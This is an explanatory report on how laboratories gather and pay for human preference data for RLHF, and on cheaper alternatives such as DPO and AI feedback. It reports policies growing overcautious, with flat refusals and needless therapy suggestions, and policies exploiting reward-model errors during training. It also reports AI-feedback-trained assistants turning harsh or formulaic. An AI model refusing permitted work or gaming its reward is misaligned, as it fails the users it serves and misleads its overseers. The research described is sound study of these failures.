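Anthropic's labelers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. The labelers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and from Upwork.

Anthropic screened its labelers much less strictly than OpenAI had. From the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data, the researchers kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They did not select labelers for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, though agreement is also harder to reach on open-ended conversation than on summaries. Bai and colleagues expected a large, diverse dataset to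 be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking. The training worked, which suggests that OpenAI's elaborate supervision was not essential.

Anthropic also avoided paying people to write example answers. Its researchers had already found that models learned much better from ranked examples than from imitating good ones (Askell, Bai and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). For the 2022 assistant, the researchers placed sample conversations in front of a model's input to make it behave well, then trained the model to behave that way without them. They first trained the reward models on rankings from websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. A language model wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. Human labor therefore went almost entirely into conversations and comparisons.

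For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly and had labelers compare responses from the new policies. This added only 22,000 comparisons, but the responses were better than those in the earlier data. To test whether data from newer models helped, the researchers trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial model, and the other mixed data from the initial, intermediate and latest models. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

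Labelers' choices became harder to predict as the models improved. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of their choices between the initial model's responses, but 67% of their choices between the newest responses. The same happened at Meta, where labelers rated more and more pairs as nearly equal.

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added labelers and the labelers got faster. If each comparison took one minute, the last batch would have taken more than 100 people a week of full-time work. Meta's reward models were still improving with more data at that point.

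Whether money was better spent on more comparisons or a larger reward model depended on the task. In a formula Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy about twice as much as doubling its size. In OpenAI's summarization project, doubling the model's size had helped more than doubling the comparisons.

### Separating helpfulness from harm

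A response that explains how to build a bomb may be helpful, but labelers should not prefer it. Labelers who are asked only which response is better must decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm, so all three laboratories collected some judgments about harm separately.

Anthropic gave labelers two tasks. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. A reward model trained on only one of the resulting datasets did worse than chance on the other. Anthropic therefore trained a single reward model on both, and larger models handled the mixture better.

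Early policies became overcautious, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame their data collection. Labelers picked the worse response at every turn, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. In its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human judgments for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness.

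DeepMind divided good behavior into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. A labeler received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether it had. The 14,576 conversations produced about 27,500 ratings. A single rule model learned from them to read a conversation and a rule and estimate the chance that Sparrow had complied. For Sparrow's replies, the reward was in essence

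R = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting.

Training Sparrow on preferences alone made its responses more popular but also made it break rules more often. When it was trained on both preferences and judgments about rule-breaking, and chose the best of eight candidate responses each time, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations designed to make it do so.

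Sparrow improved on some rules but remained weak on those covering stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against minorities, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data on these rules because they limited labelers' exposure to distressing material. That explanation fits insults and stereotypes, which had about 550 ratings each, better than medical and legal advice, which had over 1,000 each, more than several rules that Sparrow learned. Their other explanation, that web searches turned up convincing support for medical answers, seems more likely for these two rules.

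Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and switched between them:

R = safety score, if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15;
R = helpfulness score, otherwise.

On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Marking risky prompts in advance helped cover the unsafe responses it missed.

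Meta also used the labelers' statements about how strongly they preferred a response. It changed the penalty for a wrong prediction to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. The reward model then has to put a wide gap between a very good and a very bad response, while near-equal responses can stay close together. This raised accuracy on the helpfulness test only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

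### Training the policies

Anthropic kept PPO but nearly eliminated the KL penalty, setting its coefficient β to 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT. It relied more on large reward models, using up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI had used 6 billion.

To see when over-optimization began, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

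Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to √D, where D is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence. They suggest this is because changing a policy by a small amount δ raises its reward in proportion to δ, but raises the divergence in proportion to δ².

DeepMind trained Sparrow with advantage actor-critic, an older algorithm than PPO. Reinforcement learning needed five models at once, each based on a network with 80 layers. To save memory, the researchers froze the first 64 layers, so all five models could share one copy, and gave each model its own version of the rest. Sparrow also generated the user's side of conversations, which provided new situations to train on without more human labor.

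Meta mostly used a simpler procedure called rejection sampling. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the policy trains on that response as if a person had written it. Meta sampled responses only from its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the best ones. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it had learned only from the second version's outputs, so Meta began adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

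The project used PPO only in the last stage. Each step took about 330 seconds for the largest model, and training ran for 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. The months of repeated labeling and retraining were more expensive than this final run.

### Small models lost abilities and large ones gained

Bai and colleagues tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for the loss of abilities during training that OpenAI called the "alignment tax". They used standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models did worse after the training. When given no worked examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on every test except TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. They did about as well as before when given some examples.

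The same pattern appeared in programming, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. But the gains were modest, and prompting the original code model with a few examples worked slightly better than the training. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

Size may not fully explain the difference. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had generated nearly all the responses that labelers compared, so the data suited large models better. InstructGPT was more than three times as large as that model yet lost ground on several tests, so size alone does not predict the result. The two laboratories used different starting models and test formats, so their results do not settle whether large models generally gain from the method. But testing only small models would have made the method look more damaging than it was.

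### Meta's change of mind

Many of the Llama 2 researchers began the project preferring supervised fine-tuning. They valued the extra information in a written answer, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. It seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers, according to *Llama 2*.

Meta first found that it needed fewer written answers than it had expected. It got better results when it set aside millions of public examples and used several thousand careful ones from its own vendors, and it stopped collecting them at 27,540. It then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. Paying people to write more answers of that quality would have taught the model little, so Meta moved its labeling effort to comparisons. It ended up with more than 50 comparisons for every written answer.

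The researchers came to consider reinforcement learning highly effective, particularly given its cost and the time it took. They argue that labelers vary greatly in how well they write, so a model that imitates them also learns from their worst answers, and it cannot write better than the best of them. People agree more when they compare answers, and they can recognize a better answer than they could write.

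Meta's testimony is useful because its researchers started out skeptical and had a large budget. But like OpenAI in 2020, Meta did not test spending the same money on written answers instead, and it reported neither the price nor the hours of either kind of labeling. Its comparison of 180 answers shows only that ordinary written answers were no longer worth buying, and is weaker evidence of what experts could have contributed.

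### What laboratories disclose now

In 2022 Bai and colleagues called on laboratories to share preference data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. They released their own helpfulness comparisons and warned that companies might treat such data as a competitive advantage, or cite users' privacy as a reason to keep it secret.

Meta gave less detail about the scale of its human feedback data after Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how labelers compared responses from two models and sometimes edited the better one. It also explains which data was used to train the reward model and which was used for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. It gives each category's share of the comparisons but not the number of comparisons, which *Llama 2* had reported week by week.

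The more open work of 2025 came from projects that aimed to share data or reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a public collection of human preference judgments covering many tasks and languages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and AI labeling, names at least 12 models it used as judges, including versions of Claude, GPT and Qwen. These models were given nearly the same guidelines as the human labelers. When a laboratory combines human and AI labels, the total number of comparisons no longer indicates how much work people did.

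Reports on open models can give more detail about computing than about human labor. The RLHF Book cites 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. It gives no comparable figure for labelers' hours, and describes the leading research on post-training as often hidden inside large technology companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a count of comparisons like Llama 2's for the models they now sell. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how many comparisons were used to train a model, how many of them humans made, how many people did the work and for how long, or how much data the laboratory paid for and discarded.

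## Who supplies the human judgments, and what do they cost?

Laboratories rarely disclose what they pay for human judgments. But several research groups have published prices, and reporters have obtained some labelers' payslips and revenue figures for the companies that recruit them. In 2017 a comparison of two Atari clips cost less than a cent at the US minimum wage. Published prices for comparing two pieces of text are mostly between 10 cents and a dollar, and work that needs an expert can cost far more.

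### From crowdworkers to experts

Anthropic's early crowdworkers and the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI screened for InstructGPT mainly had to read carefully. As models improved, that was no longer enough, because someone without legal training, for example, can't reliably tell a correct legal argument from a merely plausible one.

Newer vendors grew by recruiting highly skilled people. Surge AI, which a former Google and Meta engineer founded in 2020, relies on highly skilled contractors instead of large pools of low-wage workers, according to the Reuters article *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025). By July 2025 it had about 50,000 contractors and only 130 employees, according to *Surge AI raises capital after profitability*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring tool and now recruits lawyers, doctors, writers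 and researchers with PhDs to evaluate models' answers, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026).

Laboratories also get judgments from their users at almost no cost. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that a company may train on these choices or use them only to compare its models. One public dataset has 33,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site that shows people two chatbots' answers side by side. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the comparisons came from 13,000 internet addresses. Laboratories can't screen these users or give them detailed instructions.

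### How an order reaches a worker

A laboratory that wants paid comparisons usually hires a vendor. Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side. Good labelers are scarce, so vendors give priority to large orders and famous customers, and a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The standard contract may forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

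The laboratory and the vendor then agree on instructions, which can be long documents full of special cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the laboratory has to book labelers weeks in advance, and it can't easily postpone the work if its model isn't ready. The vendor assigns the tasks to its contractors and sends back the results.

A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and typically lasts six weeks. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team new to the work may see no improvement but still has to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never contributes to a final model.

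The vendor keeps part of the price. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Zhidongxi, which relayed figures from financial documents seen by the news site The Information.

### The price of one comparison

Reading time greatly affects the price of a label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 an hour to mark whether short TikTok comments were hate speech. Each label cost 8.3 cents, a quarter of which was the recruitment platform's fee. That works out to about 190 comments an hour per person.

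Comparing two summaries takes longer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the cost from the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 for every 50 words. A typical task of comparing summaries of a Reddit post contained 304 words, which gives

304 / 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67.

Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 76 seconds, so this price comes to about $32 an hour. The labeler would receive only part of that.

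Other published prices are of the same order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent 10 seconds to five minutes on each pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human annotation of any kind.

Having several people judge the same pair of responses multiplies the cost. *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese study, reports a cost of ¥6.3 (about $0.88) for three people to judge each pair, or about $0.29 per judgment.

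*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher price of $1.30 per comparison, taken from an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or $1.30 to $1.55 each. The workers wrote whole conversations in which they tried to provoke a model into bad behavior, so the figure may be too high for simple comparisons, although it includes only the workers' pay. The paper also found that one widely used set of human preferences produced much worse models than another, even after standard cleaning, so the quality of comparisons matters as well as their price.

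The price range is even wider when expert work is included. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a Scale AI price list on which basic instructions are fairly cheap and a scientific report is extremely expensive. It is unclear whether the prices are per response or per conversation.

### A budget for a million comparisons

At Google's 2023 price, a million comparisons of Reddit summaries would cost $670,000. The table shows how the cost changes if the buyer discards some of the data, pays for checking or needs longer texts compared. The discard and checking rates are illustrative, because laboratories don't publish theirs.

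| What the laboratory buys to get a million usable comparisons | Judgments bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment per pair, with nothing discarded | 1,000,000 | $670,000 |
| One judgment per pair, with a fifth discarded | 1,250,000 | $837,500 |
| The same, plus a second judgment on a tenth of the pairs as a check | 1,375,000 | $921,250 |
| Three judgments per pair, with a fifth of the pairs discarded | 3,750,000 | $2,512,500 |
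| One judgment per pair, with nothing discarded, for texts of 600 words | 1,000,000 | $1,320,000 |

These totals exclude the cost of training labelers, any premium for experts and the salaries of the laboratory's own staff.

Llama 2 provides a rough check. Its examples averaged 799 tokens, or about 600 words, so at Google's price, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $1.9 million. *Multilingual Large Language Models* repeats an estimate from Lambert's newsletter that Meta actually spent about $8 million, or $5.64 per comparison. Prompt writing by Meta's labelers, discarded data, or a higher price for better labelers could partly explain the difference. The $8 million estimate could also be wrong, because Meta has not published what it paid.

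### Pay and conditions in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, gives the most detailed public account of pay, though for a different kind of labeling. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya marked descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

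The workers labeled examples of harmful text to train a content filter, a separate program that detects such text. OpenAI built the filter into ChatGPT, where it could block harmful text before users saw it, and said the work also helped to remove harmful material from training data. This was not reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the workers did not compare a model's outputs to train a reward model. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a later TIME article about Richard Mathenge, one of the workers, describes him and his colleagues as labeling toxic material to train ChatGPT not to repeat it.

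OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo found that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on their seniority and performance. Most were junior labelers with a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits, team leaders and the staff who checked the labels.

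Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. OpenAI paid about $0.45 per passage if workers labeled 250 per shift, or about $1.61 if they labeled 70. These prices are similar to those paid for comparisons elsewhere, so the price a laboratory pays for a label is a poor guide to what the worker earns.

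All four workers told Perrigo the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said the counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful, and two said they could attend only in groups. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

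Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images for a separate pilot project, including some in illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Four Sama employees said managers had told them the reason was TIME's critical report that month on Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. The contracts had been worth about $200,000, but OpenAI put the total at about $150,000 because the work ended early.

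Much less is known about what people earn for preference comparisons. Most of the InstructGPT labelers in OpenAI's survey called their pay fair, but they were answering questions from the company they worked for. The Washington Post found resentment among data workers in the Global South. The journalism magazine CJR quotes a passage from the Post in which one of them, Paul, said of the budget for the work, "None of that is trickling down to us."

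Sama's workers took home between a tenth and a sixth of what OpenAI paid Sama per hour, compared with the two-thirds that Mercor passes on to its contractors. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the first is after tax and Sama also had to run an office. But the difference is still large, probably because Sama could replace its workers much more easily than Mercor can.

### The vendors' revenue

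Scale AI's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, according to The Information. Vinn and Hu put its revenue for the whole year at $870 million and Surge's at more than $1 billion. Scale expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

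Meta then bought 49% of Scale in a deal that valued the company at nearly $29 billion, and hired its chief executive. Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI planned to take their work elsewhere because they feared that Meta would learn their research priorities. A vendor can tell from a laboratory's orders what the laboratory wants its next model to do, so laboratories choose vendors based on trust as well as price.

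Mercor has grown the fastest. Its annualized revenue, which extrapolates a recent period's revenue to a full year, rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later and $760 million at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimates. It reached $3 billion in October 2026. Actual revenue lags behind this measure when a company is growing quickly. According to The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was about $360 million. These figures include the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

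About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so losing a single customer could hurt it. It lost Meta's business because of a security breach in early 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor is now looking for other buyers, and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese AI developers as customers (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

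Nobody has good statistics for the whole market. The magazine feature *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that laboratories spend more than $10 billion a year on data, with about five companies accounting for most of it. That is modest beside the laboratories' other costs. OpenAI alone spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an internal OpenAI forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in one year, which could include licensed text as well as labelers' work.

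### Comparisons, expert tasks and training environments

These revenues cover much more than preference data, because vendors also sell tasks written by experts. A lawyer might write a task in which a model must find the mistake in a contract, along with either the answer or a list of points that a good response should cover. Software or another model can then grade as many attempts as training requires, whereas a comparison records a judgment about only two outputs. A task like this may take hours to write, so it costs far more than a comparison.

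A training environment is a working imitation of software, such as a company's accounting system, in which a model practices a job. An automatic check determines whether the model succeeded. People still design the environment and the check, but nobody needs to judge each attempt. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds such environments, in July 2026. Zhidongxi reports that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings.

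None of the revenue figures separate these products. Vinn and Hu linked demand for Surge's services in 2025 to the growing importance of reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Foody's 2026 announcement emphasizes training and evaluating models on real professional work. Lambert says that, apart from preference data, laboratories now mainly want people to write prompts and difficult tasks. Vendors' revenue could therefore keep rising even if laboratories bought fewer comparisons.

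### Did human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that the total cost of data labeling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training that year's leading models. They compared the revenue of major labeling vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported training costs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that once a laboratory has its chips and research, human data is the main cost of training one more frontier model.

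The two sides of this ratio cover different work. The vendors' revenue came from all their customers and included evaluation, expert-written tasks and data for unreleased models. The compute figure covers only each model's final training run. It leaves out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centers, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their footnotes.

Counting more of the compute reverses the result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Scale and Surge together took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers that year, less than half of OpenAI's total for the two.

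Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The whole market can't have grown that much, because Scale's sales were already around $100 million in the first half of 2023. Growth of 88-fold would have required a market of at least $8.8 billion in 2024, more than four times the combined revenue of Scale and Surge. An average of the companies' growth rates could be that high, because a startup that began with almost no revenue would count as much as Scale.

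Their two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per item:

| Model | Training items | Compute | Human data at $100 an item | Price at which data and compute cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model | 140,000 | $500,000 | $14 million | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries | 600 | $360 | $60,000 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang note that human data would still cost more than compute if the true price were $10 per item. This is reasonable for problems that an expert has to write and solve. But the $14 million figure is an estimate of what MiniMax's data would have cost if people had labeled all of it at $100 per item, and MiniMax did not disclose what it spent. Both models also learned from answers that software could check, so we can't learn the cost of human preferences from either case. At $0.67 each, the price for comparing summaries, 140,000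 items would cost about $94,000, less than a fifth of the cost of MiniMax's compute.

The claim holds up better for fine-tuning alone. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rented for $1.75 an hour. At $0.50 to $1.00 each, human annotations for those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Larger models need far more compute per example, but the rough estimate for InstructGPT also supports the claim.

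Llama 2's preference data may have cost about as much as its pretraining. Meta used about 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain the whole family of models, which would cost $6.6 million at $2 an hour, while the comparisons cost the estimated $8 million. By 2024 laboratories were spending far more on compute, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without counts of the laboratories' comparisons.

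## Have cheaper methods replaced human preference training?

Cheaper methods have replaced parts of human preference training. Since late 2022, developers have learned to train on comparisons without a reward model, to have AI systems make the comparisons, and to replace comparisons with automatic checks on some tasks. Each change removes a different cost. Leading laboratories still use human preferences, but outsiders can no longer tell how much.

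### Training directly on comparisons

With PPO, a laboratory has to train a reward model and then have the policy write new outputs throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

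the reward minus the KL penalty. PPO searches for the best policy by trial and error, but researchers already knew a formula for it:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, takes each output's probability under the starting model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, use the formula to rewrite the goal as

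β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*),

where KL(π, π*) is the KL divergence of the policy from π*. Only this second term depends on the policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the goal is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and β is 0.5, the products are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 for A and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives A a probability of 88% and B 12%.

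In practice nobody can calculate Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible summaries of 48 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Two outputs for the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels:

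P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π*(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π*(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]).

In the example, the difference inside σ is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 1, which is the original difference in reward. The formula now contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and fits the formula to the labelers' choices, using the same penalty as reward model training.

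Each training step makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected output. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's writing can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the frozen copy of the starting model. It takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token by a rule of thumb, compared with 20 for PPO, and the policy generates no text during training. One pass over all 64,832 comparisons for OpenAI's larger summarization policy of 2020 would have taken about 0.03 petaflop/s-days, if each post and summary together came to 400 tokens. The PPO run took about 2.4. But DPO would still have needed the comparisons, which took people thousands of hours to make.

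### DPO against PPO

In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue test had no strong competing model, because Rafailov and colleagues could not find settings at which a publicly available PPO model beat a model with no further training.

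Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether poor tuning had held PPO back. Given five attempts at each introductory programming problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning but only 18.0% after PPO with small batches. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised PPO's result to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

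Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in DPO itself. Suppose the starting model writes output A half the time, output B half the time and output C never, and a labeler prefers A to B. DPO's training loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when the probability of B is zero. A policy that writes C 90% of the time and A the rest therefore has the same loss as a policy that always writes A. PPO would not produce C, because its KL penalty is infinite for any output the starting model never writes.

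In a similar result with real data, a model trained with DPO on a set of safety comparisons gave safe answers 55% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. The comparisons involved answers unlike those the starting model would write. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised DPO's rate to 72%. When the researchers then had the model being trained write new answers, ranked them with a reward model and repeated the process, DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful. This also brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was meant to remove.

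*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested the two methods using the same preference comparisons and starting models. PPO did better on every dataset. Its average lead was 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

These differences are small enough that a team without reinforcement learning experience may reasonably choose DPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically restrict DPO to clean data and models that already behave well. Meta nevertheless used it for Llama 3, one of the largest open projects of its time. DPO reduces spending on compute and engineering, but someone still has to supply the comparisons.

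### AI systems as labelers

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles. Training had two stages. In the first, a model that people had trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, four times for each prompt. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but its final rewrite calls the plan an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

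In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers and one of the principles to a separate language model, in a multiple-choice question asking which answer was better. They recorded the probability it gave to each option, so the data showed how close each choice was. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a reward model. The reinforcement learning was the same as before.

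Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harm. It also explained its objections instead of flatly refusing. But the test favored it, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the other assistant had learned from earlier comparisons in which labelers rewarded evasion. Training on human comparisons made under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

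AI feedback also had its own form of over-optimization. Assistants trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. With human labelers, the same change would have required new instructions and a new round of labeling.

People still did much of the work. Their comparisons made up 43% of the reward model's training data, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The researchers chose the principles, in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way, and wrote worked examples to show the model how to apply them. Crowdworkers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the results.

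### Do AI labels work as well?

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels on equal terms in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They took existing sets of human comparisons and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each kind of label, then trained a small policy against each reward model.

For each pair, the labeling model first wrote out its reasoning, then gave the probability that each answer was better. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favor an answer for its position. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

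Human raters then compared the trained policies with each other and with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning:

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (64% for the fine-tuned model) | 76% | 88% |

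When raters compared the two policies' summaries, they chose each policy's half the time. This is surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted only 74% of human choices between summaries, compared with 79% for the one trained on human labels. Evidently, a less accurate reward model can still move a policy in roughly the right direction, at least when the policy is small and the task is fairly easy.

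The labeling model did not have to be larger than the policy. When a model of the same size as the policy did the labeling, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. The researchers also had this small model score each output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a reward model, and raters preferred those summaries to the fine-tuned model's 74% of the time. None of the labeling models had gone through reinforcement learning, so their labels did not simply reproduce an earlier round of human comparisons. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

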